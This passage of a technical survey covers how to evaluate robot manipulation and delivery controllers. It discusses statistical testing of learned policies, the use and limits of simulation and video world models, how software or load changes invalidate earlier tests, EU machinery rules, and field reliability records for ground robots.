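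Two versions of a towel-folding policy, one trained for longer than the other, succeeded 56 and 92 percent of the time over 50 runs each. STEP would have identified the better one after 19 to 23 runs of each. Two open-source policies succeeded 68 and 76 percent of the time at putting a carrot on a plate, and STEP had still not identified the better one after 100 runs of each.

In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), Snyder, Badithela and colleagues extended this approach to partial credit. A policy that completes 90 percent of a task and one that never moves both score zero if researchers count only full successes. The new test works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of runs the researchers multiply it by

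1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which they set from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, so they can check after every pair and stop when it does. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight full successes for the new policy against eight complete failures for the old one would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. On existing data that included more than 4,500 physical runs, the method needed up to 70 percent fewer runs than fixed-size tests and up to 50 percent fewer than sequential tests that count only full successes.

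Partial credit helps researchers choose between policies, but a robot that carries a parcel 90 percent of the way has still failed to deliver it. Vincent and colleagues point out a related limitation of comparisons, which is that they do not show how good either policy is. A policy that succeeds in 20 percent of runs may be clearly better than one that succeeds in 10 percent, but both fail too often for a hospital to use.

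In one of the most carefully controlled studies, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team asked whether a policy trained first on hundreds of tasks and then on one particular task outperforms a policy trained on that task alone. The team made 1,800 physical runs, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. For each starting arrangement of objects, they ran all the policies in random order. The person running the trials did not know which policy was which, and reset the scene by matching the camera's view to a stored image. Other staff later rechecked about 27 percent of a larger set of runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 percent of cases.

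The broadly trained policies did better overall, but in individual tasks the difference was often too small to establish. Under normal conditions, they had a clearly higher success rate in two of three familiar tasks and two of five long, unfamiliar ones, such as coring and slicing an apple. When partial credit was given, they were clearly better in four of the five long tasks. The team warned that, with the usual smaller samples, "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

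The team deliberately made the tasks hard enough for success rates of around 50 percent, where differences are easiest to see, so these rates don't estimate how the robot would perform for a customer. Their intervals also apply only to the networks they tested, and training the same design again could produce a better or worse one. After the trials, they found an error in how the training program had scaled some of the data. Repeating the physical runs with corrected policies would have cost too much, so they checked the effect in a smaller simulated experiment.

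In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) addressed the narrow range of conditions in most trials. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and scenes and made 612 comparisons, each between two policies whose identities they didn't know. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and ranked all seven by average score. The ranking from paired comparisons was much closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. But the reference came from the same tasks as the comparisons, which gave the new method an advantage.

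The evaluators' choices make the trials more varied, but the trials are not a random sample of any customer's work, and a ranking does not give a probability of success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of runs per policy, though the totals imply 612 runs of each. It also notes that the Toyota team did not calculate its figure of 50 runs from a required precision.

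For a single success rate, the survey recommends about 100 physical runs in each condition, for a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends the same minimum for claims about individual tasks, and puts the margin for ten runs at about 30 points when the success rate is near 50 percent. Practice is changing slowly. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows the Toyota team's method of reporting, which shows the whole range of plausible success rates, but *Beyond Binary Success* still describes 10 to 60 physical runs as typical. Sixty runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 95 percent. The Toyota team found that getting enough data from physical trials alone was too expensive, so it added more than 47,000 simulated runs.

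## Simulation as a substitute for physical trials

Engineers can run thousands of simulated deliveries overnight, on many computers at once, without wearing out a robot or endangering anyone. The more closely these runs match physical ones, the more they add to a guarantee, but engineers need some physical runs to check how close the match is.

### What a simulator has to reproduce

Engineers can test a program that classifies photographs by reusing the same set of photographs after every change. They can't do this with a reactive controller, because each command moves the robot and so changes its next sensor reading. If a new version of the delivery robot turns left where the old one turned right, the old recording contains no readings from the left-hand path. The simulator has to calculate the sensor readings at the robot's current position, then the movement that the controller's command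 produces, and repeat this at each new position. An error in either calculation carries over into the next one.

The controller often corrects such errors. If the simulated wheels slip too little, go to goal still steers towards the beacon and the simulated robot merely arrives early. But where the robot's path can split, a tiny error may decide the outcome. Suppose that the delivery robot sums its behaviours and has stalled 0.45 metres from a thin post. If it stands y metres to one side of the line through the post and the beacon, the post pushes it further to that side at

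0.1/0.45² × y/0.45 ≈ 1.1y metres per second

The offset doubles about every 0.6 seconds, so one millimetre grows to ten centimetres in about four seconds. If a simulator places the post two millimetres too far to one side, the simulated robot can therefore pass it on the wrong side. If that side leads to a dead end, the real delivery may succeed while the simulated one fails.

Contact with objects has a similar effect. In *Particle Traces for Detecting Divergent Robot Behavior*, Zapolsky and Drumwright (2016) simulated a four-legged robot at a three-centimetre curb, with small random variations in the model. The robot cleared the curb in every run when it lifted its feet four centimetres, and struck it in every run when it lifted them two centimetres. When it lifted them three centimetres, it cleared the curb in some runs, but in others it struck the curb, which stopped it from turning. Zapolsky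 and Drumwright expected the real robot to be hard to predict only when it lifted its feet three centimetres.

The reality gap is the difference between a robot's simulated and real behaviour. The term comes from evolutionary robotics, in which a computer breeds controllers over many generations by selecting and altering those that score well. In the mid-1990s, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, bred small neural networks in simulation and ran them on a real Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. One network, bred without sensor or motor noise, circled the simulated room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, and it eventually hit objects. Another network, bred with twice the real noise, needed the extra noise to drive forward, and it made the real robot jitter from side to side. Realistic noise gave the closest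 match, though the researchers judged this by subjective scores.

### Ranking controllers

Most recent comparisons of simulated and real runs concern learned policies for robot arms. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five controllers on the same 45 arrangements of objects, once each in simulation and on a real low-cost arm. Four were learned policies trained on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model that wrote code to move the arm and called one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects.

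| Controller | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm | Overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 |

The simulation ranked all five correctly, although the last two differed by only one run on the real arm, so repeating the trials could easily reverse their order. It also overestimated every success rate, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than its simulated copy and the arm knocked it out of place more easily.

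Other simulators underestimate real success rates. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports two policies that stacked dishes successfully in every real run but in only 34 and 64 percent of simulated runs. A buyer therefore cannot treat a simulated success rate as a safe lower limit, or simply reduce it by a standard amount.

Researchers usually summarise how well simulated results match real ones as a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of results rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 if they have no such relation. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a simulator that overstates every success rate by 30 points can still have a correlation of 1. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared 12 combinations of policy, scene and condition, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs of each. The correlation was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation, but the simulation did not show how unsafe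 each policy was.

How well simulation matches reality also depends on the task. In *X2Real* (2026), one policy's real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.96 across general tasks, but 0.74 with three tasks that required precision added. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 percent of real runs and in none of the simulated ones. In the general tasks it could make up for the simulator's errors by trying again, but in the precise ones a single mistake mattered more.

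A simulator that ranks policies correctly in one laboratory may still rank them poorly in another. SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms, ranked policies well in its developers' tests. Hickok cites a later study, with 1,115 real runs of five policies, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking from the real runs.

### Video models as simulators

To build a conventional simulator, engineers have to model the shape, weight and friction of every object. A learned world model, which is a neural network trained on video, avoids this work by predicting the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The policy responds to the predicted images as if they came from real cameras.

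*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo for this purpose. The researchers compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real runs, using eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot and five tasks. For familiar scenes, they tested 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The predicted success rates ranked the eight versions accurately but were too low.

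The researchers then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects to the scenes, and recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that having to pick up a new object would reduce success most and that nearby soft toys would reduce it least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this came from one policy and only four kinds of change.

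The simulated runs lasted eight seconds, and people had to watch the videos to judge success. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. A ten-minute delivery lasts 75 times as long as one of these runs, which leaves far more time for such errors to build up.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong positive correlations for versions of four policies, on tasks that included threading a rope and sweeping a pile, but some bias remained. The direction of the bias matters to a buyer because Veo's low predictions might lead a hospital to reject a good robot, while predictions that are too high might lead it to accept a bad one. Hickok cites evidence that released world models often predict success in runs that actually failed.

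### Searching for failures

Engineers can also use simulation to look for conditions in which a robot fails. Zapolsky and Drumwright simulate many copies of a robot, each with slightly different limb lengths, masses, friction, sensor noise and delays. They tried this with Links, a real four-legged robot that had to walk in a circle for 20 seconds, using gait cycles that lasted between 0.6 and 1.5 seconds. At gait durations where none of the simulated copies fell, the real robot completed the walk. Where some copies fell, the real robot fell after ten seconds, and where all of them fell, it fell on its first step.

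Running such a search on a physical robot can endanger people. Google DeepMind's researchers instead edited hazards into images and ran the policy in Veo. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close it. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated these scenes with props. They give examples but don't report how many predicted hazards turned out to be false alarms.

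If engineers can reproduce a failure on the real robot, a guarantee that the failure never happens is false. A guarantee of 99 percent success is false only if the conditions that cause the failure are common enough, for instance if the robot always fails in them and they occur in more than one percent of deliveries.

However, a search that finds no failures does not establish a guarantee. If the simulator does not model glass walls, for example, the search cannot find failures caused by range sensors missing them. As with the pairwise test runs, the failure rate during a search is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

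### Combining simulated and physical runs

Engineers can use physical runs to correct a simulated success rate. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 90 of 100 physical deliveries, drawn at random from a hospital's log of its porters' trips. The engineers simulate the same 100 deliveries and get 95 successes. They then simulate 10,000 more from the same log, and 92 percent succeed. The simulation overestimated the success rate on the first 100 deliveries by five points, so they subtract five from 92 and estimate a real success rate of 87 percent. This estimate is lower than the 90 percent measured physically because the first 100 deliveries were easier than average, at least in simulation.

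Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a more general version:

estimate = F̄ − β(Ḡ − Ḡ′)

F̄ is the average result of the physical runs, Ḡ is the average of their simulated counterparts, and Ḡ′ is the average of the extra simulated runs. The engineers set β according to how well the simulation predicts the physical results. In the delivery example β is 1, so the estimate is 90 − (95 − 92) = 87 percent. If the simulation has no predictive value, β is 0 and the estimate is the physical average.

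Let ρ be the correlation between the physical and simulated results of the same runs. The simulation then accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in the physical results, and unlimited extra simulated runs remove the uncertainty due to that share. The rest, 1 − ρ², shrinks only with more physical runs. With the best choice of β, n physical runs are therefore worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation ρ | What 100 physical runs are worth |
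|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume unlimited extra simulated runs. With 1,000 extra simulated runs, a correlation of 0.8 makes 100 physical runs equivalent to 239.

Luo and colleagues measured how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles in 138 real intersection scenes and in computer reconstructions of them. The real and simulated measurements had a correlation of 0.995, and adding 781 simulated scenes made the estimate as precise as one from 807 real scenes. The simulator worked from recordings of real drives, which probably helps to explain the close match. For a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, the correlation over 200 pairs of real and simulated runs was only 0.07, and adding simulated runs did not reduce the number of physical runs needed. The researchers then used 40 of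 the pairs to train a network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This reduced the variance of the estimate by about 6 percent compared with using all 200 physical runs alone.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) wanted confidence intervals that hold for any number of runs, however small. They used prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects a large set of easily obtained predictions with a small set of real measurements, as in the delivery example. A robot arm handled about 120 real objects, and they repeatedly drew 60 paired results from these tests.

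| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Extra simulations | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up a tomato, five positions | about 0.7 | 700 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | about 2,100 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | about 2,100 | none |

At a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives a saving of about half. The actual saving was smaller, mainly because an interval that is valid for small samples has to be wider. Badithela and colleagues also tested the kind of interval Luo and colleagues use. On artificial data with a known average, it was sometimes narrower, but when it was, it contained the true average less often than it should have.

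In the last row of the table, π0 scored 98 percent on average, so there was little variation for the simulation to predict. This is a serious limitation for guarantees, which usually concern robots that rarely fail. Suppose the delivery robot fails in one percent of both real and simulated runs, and half the real failures coincide with simulated ones. The correlation is then about 0.5, so the simulation adds only as much information as a third more physical runs would. The engineers would also have to estimate that correlation from about three failures in 299 physical runs. If there are no failures, the physical results don't vary, the correlation is undefined, and the engineers must rely on the zero-failure rule again.

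### Measuring the correlation

Engineers have to measure the correlation ρ on the real robot, because a comparison between two simulators can greatly overstate it. When Badithela and colleagues ran π0 in two versions of their simulator with different lighting, the correlation between the versions was 0.97, but the correlation between the simulator and the real arm was 0.59. Under the formula, 100 runs would be worth about 1,950 with the first correlation and 153 with the second.

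The correlation also has to come from matched runs of one controller. Across Hickok's five controllers, the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.90, but this measures how well the simulation ranks controllers. Of the 225 pairs of individual runs, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm. The correlation calculated from these totals is about 0.46, and part of that comes from differences between the controllers.

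To match simulated runs with real ones, researchers have to reproduce each starting arrangement closely. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the operator moved the real objects until they lined up with a simulated image laid over the live camera picture. Some variation remains however carefully the operator does this. If a robot's success depends entirely on the random turns of its wander behaviour, even a perfect simulator's results will have zero correlation with the real ones, because the simulated and real robots make different turns.

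A correction to simulated results that works for one controller can be wrong for another. Hickok's tests used the same simulator and arrangements of objects for Galaxea 0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Galaxea 0.5 had six more successes in simulation than on the real arm. Subtracting six from GR00T N1.7's 25 simulated successes would have predicted 19 on the real arm, but it achieved 11.

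## Experiments on change: what one alteration does to earlier results

Engineers who cannot repeat every test after every change would like to keep their results for the parts they did not change. Brooks promised something close to this in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. He described how to build a complete controller for the lowest layer, debug it thoroughly and then add new layers on top. "We never alter that system," he wrote of the finished layer.

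### A tested layer in new situations

Adding a wandering layer to Brooks's robot leaves the lowest layer's code unchanged, but that layer's commands may no longer reach the wheels. To prevent collisions, the lowest layer has one module that turns the robot away from nearby objects and another that halts it when something is directly ahead. Once the wandering layer is running, its headings replace the first module's commands to the steering module and block any further ones for a set time. Only the halt signal works exactly as it did in the original tests. The robot still steers around obstacles because the wandering layer takes them into account, but it does so with code that the first tests did not include.

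The new layer also takes the robot to new places. In a long test of the lowest layer alone, the robot mostly stands still in an open space. After Brooks added wandering, the roughly calibrated sonars made the robot overshoot to spots where the avoidance layer reacted. The third layer led to the stall in front of a wall. Tests of the lowest layer alone could not have revealed either problem, because that layer never directs the robot toward anything.

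In 1991 Hartley, a critic whom Gat quotes at length, called insufficient modularity the most important problem with subsumption. Higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so designers cannot develop the layers independently. Hartley found that even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller.

Later designs reduced this interference. In the version that Harper and Winfield use, a higher-ranked module overrides only the output of a lower one. Gat describes two robots, Tooth and Rocky III, whose higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of suppressing their results. Both ran dozens of trials without failing. Herbert, a subsumption robot that collected soda cans, has no recorded flawless run of its full task. Gat adds that Herbert's task was much more ambitious, so the comparison does not show how much the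 layering mattered. A cleaner connection between layers also does not stop a new layer from driving the robot into untested situations.

### A heavier load

Some changes do not involve the software. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2.0 m/s². The formula for runtime guards gives a stopping distance of 1.01 metres, so the engineers make the robot brake for anything within 1.1 metres, and it passes its tests.

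The hospital then starts sending heavier parcels, which reduce the robot's deceleration to 1.2 m/s². The robot still covers 0.45 metres before the brakes take effect, but the braking distance grows from 0.56 to 0.94 metres, for a total of 1.39 metres. If a bed stands in the corridor, the robot has 0.65 metres left when it begins to brake, and it hits the bed at about 0.8 metres per second.

The code has not changed. A formal check like the one on RAVON would still succeed, because the program still commands a speed of zero at 1.1 metres. The record of safe stops is still accurate, but the robot made those stops with a lighter load.

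The engineers could raise the threshold to 1.4 metres, which will make the robot stop more often in a busy corridor, or lower the top speed to 1.3 metres per second, which will make it drive more slowly. After either change, they have to measure again how many parcels arrive within ten minutes. They could have avoided this by basing the original threshold on the weakest braking they expected, as in a robust proof.

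### A controller that differs once in a thousand steps

Now suppose the load stays the same and the engineers install a new version of the controller. At each step, if the two versions have agreed so far, the new command differs from the old one with a probability of at most 0.001. At ten steps a second, a one-minute trip has 600 steps.

To find out how much the failure rate can change, imagine two copies of the robot in identical corridors, with the same people and the same random wheel slip. One copy runs the old controller and the other runs the new one. As long as their commands agree, the copies stay in the same position and receive the same sensor readings. The probability that they agree on the first step is at least 0.999. For the first two steps it is at least 0.999², and for the whole trip it is at least

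0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.549

When they agree throughout, both trips end in the same way. The results can differ only in the remaining cases, so

|new failure rate − old failure rate| ≤ 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.451

The failure rate can therefore rise or fall by up to about 45 percentage points. For n steps and a disagreement probability of ε per step, the change is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. A ten-minute delivery has 6,000 steps, which raises this limit to 99.8 points, too high to be useful. To keep the limit to one point for that delivery, ε would have to be below about 1.7 in a million.

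The bound describes the worst case, in which every disagreement changes the result. This would happen if the old robot never failed and each unusual command from the new controller sent it down the stairs. Most changes do far less. If the new controller drives the robot 0.1 metres per second too fast for a single step, the robot ends up one centimetre further on, and go to goal corrects for this at the next step. The same centimetre can matter if the robot has stalled in front of a thin post, since it may determine which side the robot passes on. Engineers cannot work out which of these cases they have from the number of disagreements.

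The bound also covers only changes in the commands. If one copy carried a heavier load, the two would separate the first time they braked, even though both received the same command.

### One change at a time in learned policies

Researchers learn what a change usually does by altering one condition and holding the rest fixed. Most recent experiments of this kind test learned policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which the best open policies succeed in 93 to 98 percent of runs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions.

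Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, applied seven kinds of change to ten policies, one kind at a time. Later researchers ran newer policies through the same kinds of change, including w²VLA in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026). The table gives success rates in percent for five of the changes:

| Policy | Source | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Object layout | Starting pose | Wording |
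|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 37.2 | 81.5 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 6.6 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | Fei and colleagues | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| w²VLA | *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* | 88.6 | 9.8 | 87.0 | – | – | 88.6 |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 | 96.2 | 91.2 |

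OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and UniVLA all succeed in about 95 percent of unchanged runs, but after a change of camera their success rates range from 4 to 60 percent. A high score before a change therefore gives a buyer little idea of the score afterwards. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found the same with six newer policies. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the highest average under unchanged conditions, dropped to 73.9 percent across all the changes and to 40.2 percent when the camera moved.

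The columns are harder to compare, because changes of camera and lighting have no common scale. Some camera changes were large. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene by 15 degrees or more. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 94.9 percent success with altered lighting and 65.7 percent with an altered camera, but notes that some categories of change are more difficult than others.

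Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, dealt with this by grading each change. They left the tasks alone and altered only the robot's hardware and set-up, in eleven ways and at five levels of severity. For example, they twisted the camera mount by 2 degrees at the lowest level and 25 at the highest. They made 500 simulated runs of each policy in each condition. Across the eight policies that they tested fully, the average success rates were:

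| Severity | Success |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.2% |
| 1 | 91.4% |
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 76.7% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 5 | 50.9% |

Small changes thus lowered success only slightly on average. At the middle level, the effect varied greatly with which part had changed. Moving the scene camera reduced success to 44.8 percent, but errors in the arm position reported to the policy had no measurable effect. The policies apparently located the arm from camera images and relied little on the reported position.

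Cui and colleagues also ran the controller at rates between 5 and 100 times a second, instead of the 20 used in training. Across these rates, π0.5 averaged 84.6 percent success and a policy called Cosmos averaged 41.9, although both had scored about 97 percent before the change. A policy that tolerated one change could still fail often under another. X-VLA succeeded 96.8 percent of the time when the arm carried out its commands in a rotated frame, but only 29.5 percent when the scene camera moved.

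A shifted sensor can also cause problems for a behaviour-based robot, but engineers can calculate the effect in advance, whereas for a network they have to run the test. In the first example of the delivery robot, a box stands 30 degrees to the right. If someone knocks the sensor ring round so that the box appears straight ahead, the summed command changes from 0.15 metres per second forward and 0.25 left to 0.10 forward and 0.05 left, and the robot barely turns away from the box.

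### Success for the wrong reason

A success rate that stays high after a change can also be misleading. Policies in these tests often did well with rewritten instructions, but this does not show that they understood them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the policies' success rates dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

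When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood. In one group of tasks, moving the objects reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to 38 percent. These policies had largely memorised where things were, and they would have passed a test that only reworded the instructions.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) altered what the cameras showed while the arm was moving. With the target object partly or wholly hidden, π0.5 still succeeded in 93.4 percent of runs, compared with 97.2 percent normally. When one camera supplied delayed, frozen or replayed images, π0.5 succeeded in only 20.5 percent, and the other five policies also fell below 35 percent. A camera driver update that delays images could therefore do more harm than an obstructed view.

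### Physical tests and combined changes

Evidence from real robots is similar but much more limited. The clearest case is the ice-pouring policy that Vincent and colleagues tested, which rarely succeeded once another red object was in view. In *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026), a real arm put an object in a box in the standard arrangement, but frequently failed when researchers changed the object's pose, the arm's starting position or the box's location.

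*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) found that the effect of a new camera position varied by task. On a task with a headphone stand, a policy trained on several viewpoints succeeded in 5 of 30 runs from new viewpoints. A policy trained with a different method succeeded in 14 of 30 runs on that task and in all 30 runs of a task with a laptop lid.

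*LIBERO-VPro* includes 200 runs of two policies on a real arm. As in simulation, both policies did badly when they lost a camera view or faced an unfamiliar layout. Delayed images caused a uniform collapse in performance in simulation, but on the real arm their effect depended on the policy and the task.

Engineers also cannot infer the combined effect of two changes from tests of each one alone. Suppose a policy keeps 80 percent of its successes when the camera is moved and 70 percent when the robot starts in a new pose. If the effects were independent, it would keep 56 percent under both changes. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs of each pair, and the model consistently did worse than this calculation would predict.

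More varied training helps with some changes. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with a new starting pose. Cui and colleagues found that a policy trained on these altered scenes did better than the original when the scene camera changed, but was within two percentage points of it on rotated commands and every other kind of change that was not in its training.

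### "Changing anything changes everything"

Retraining is itself a change. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and other engineers at Google, sums up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". A trained model mixes its inputs, so if one input starts to behave differently, retraining can change the weight the model gives to all the others. The same applies when engineers add an input, select different training data or adjust a training setting.

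A behaviour-based controller is better protected in this respect, because editing *wander* leaves the code of *avoid obstacle* unchanged. The maxim can still hold for the robot's behaviour, though. The new version of *wander* takes the robot to different places, where *avoid obstacle* receives different readings, so the robot's performance may change.

The maxim is too strong as a prediction for either kind of robot. In the LIBERO-RIG tests, the mildest changes lowered performance by about two percentage points on average, and some changes had no measurable effect. The maxim is more useful as a warning that engineers cannot assume a small change is harmless.

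### Ways to limit re-testing

Software engineers have three common methods for deciding what to test again. One is the component contract, which lists assumptions about a part's inputs and surroundings and states what the part is guaranteed to do if they hold. The contract for the delivery robot's stopping behaviour might list a speed of at most 1.5 m/s and braking of at least 2.0 m/s² as assumptions, and guarantee that the robot stops before it touches a stationary object. The heavier load makes the braking assumption false, so an engineer can see immediately which guarantee is in doubt.

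A contract fails when it leaves out an assumption that matters, such as the absence of glass walls. In Jaeger's example of coupled behaviours, the unstated assumption was that the centre of the circle did not move. The robot can also fail when every contract holds. For example, "go to goal" and "avoid obstacle" can cancel each other out while each satisfies its contract.

Change-impact analysis traces every connection from the altered part to other parts of the program, so that engineers can skip testing the parts the change cannot affect. Kiekbusch did something similar when she removed the components that could not affect the answer to her question. The method works less well when behaviours influence one another through the surroundings. Gat quotes Hartley on Brooks's proposal to replace direct connections between modules with communication "through the world". This leaves engineers fewer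 direct connections to trace, but changing how one module moves the robot still alters what the others sense.

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers repeat after every change. It reliably catches old faults that return, but a short suite can easily miss a moderate decline in performance. If an update lowers the delivery robot's success rate from 99 to 95 percent, the robot still has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 test deliveries without a failure. Developers can also fit a robot to a suite that never varies, as the high-scoring policies on LIBERO show.

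When a change affects few commands, engineers can save a lot of driving by replaying old recordings. They feed the sensor readings from past deliveries into the new controller, give *wander* the same random numbers as before, and count the deliveries in which at least one command differs. A recording is valid up to the first difference, since the new robot would have made the same journey until then. If 299 randomly chosen deliveries contain no difference, the engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the update would affect at most one delivery in a hundred. The failure rate then changes by at most one percentage point, by the argument about the two copies.

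This method requires the same hardware and operating conditions as before. It also gives no useful limit for a retrained network that produces slightly different commands at almost every step, because every delivery would count as changed. The engineers then need new physical or simulated runs.

### What the rules require after a modification

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service. The change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

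Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new risk assessment, technical documentation and conformity assessment. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt.

This definition leaves out many changes that void earlier test results. An update that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, even if it alters thousands of commands. If the hospital loads the robot beyond its limit and compensates by lowering the top speed, the robot may not need a new protective device, so that change could also fall outside the definition. The definition also concerns only safety, so an owner's change that halved the number of parcels delivered would not count if it made nobody less safe.

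The regulation also requires certain control systems to log each version of safety software installed after the machine goes into use, and to keep that record for five years after each installation. An investigator can then at least find out which version was running.

A new edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in 2025. The standard covers industrial robot arms, so it would not apply to the delivery robot. One part covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it. The other covers the complete application, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the task, and calls for a risk assessment of the whole. A factory that fits a heavier gripper therefore has to review that assessment and check the protective measures that depend on the arm's movement. The standard also calls for manufacturers to state stopping times and distances for different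 loads and speeds, so the factory can look up how much further the arm will travel before it stops with the new gripper.

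## Records from robots in service

A hospital that installs the delivery robot collects evidence from the first working day. At 60 trips a day, the robot makes 299 deliveries in less than a week and more than 20,000 in a year, in real corridors among patients. Few test programmes last that long. But a service record is not planned like a trial. Staff may send the robot out only when the corridors are quiet, the manufacturer may update its software every month, and a porter who frees a stuck robot may not report it.

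### Ground robots in the early 2000s

*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reported that robots used in urban search and rescue and by the military ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. One study followed the rescue work at the World Trade Center, and another covered two years of regular use of 13 robots, which averaged eight hours between failures and were available for work less than half the time. In robots built for outdoor use, the vehicle caused 42 percent of failures and the control system 29 percent.

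If failures occur at a steady average rate, the probability that a robot runs for t hours without one is

e^(−t/M)

where M is the mean time between failures. With M at eight hours, a robot has a 98 percent chance of getting through a ten-minute delivery and a 37 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour shift. With M at 20 hours, the figure for a delivery rises to 99.2 percent. Only the most reliable of these robots could therefore have met the delivery robot's 99 percent criterion, even if every trip without a breakdown had ended at the right door.

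People drove most rescue robots of that period by remote control, so the figures are weak evidence about behaviour-based controllers. The figures still matter to a buyer because a guarantee covers the whole robot, and a broken wheel can stop a delivery just as a wrong command can.

The averages also depend on where the robots worked. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* extends the mean time to failure to include the effect of operating conditions. Suppose a robot runs for 20 hours between failures on smooth floors and 6 hours on rubble. It averages about 16 hours between failures if it spends 90 percent of its time on smooth floors, and about 9 hours if it splits its time equally between the two. Someone who sees only the averages could mistake a change of workplace for a fault in the robot.

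### The miles needed to match human drivers

Driverless taxis have a much larger public record. They are not behaviour-based robots in the original sense, because they plan their movements by predicting what other road users will do. But their engineers also have to judge a complete machine in surroundings they do not control, while its software keeps changing.

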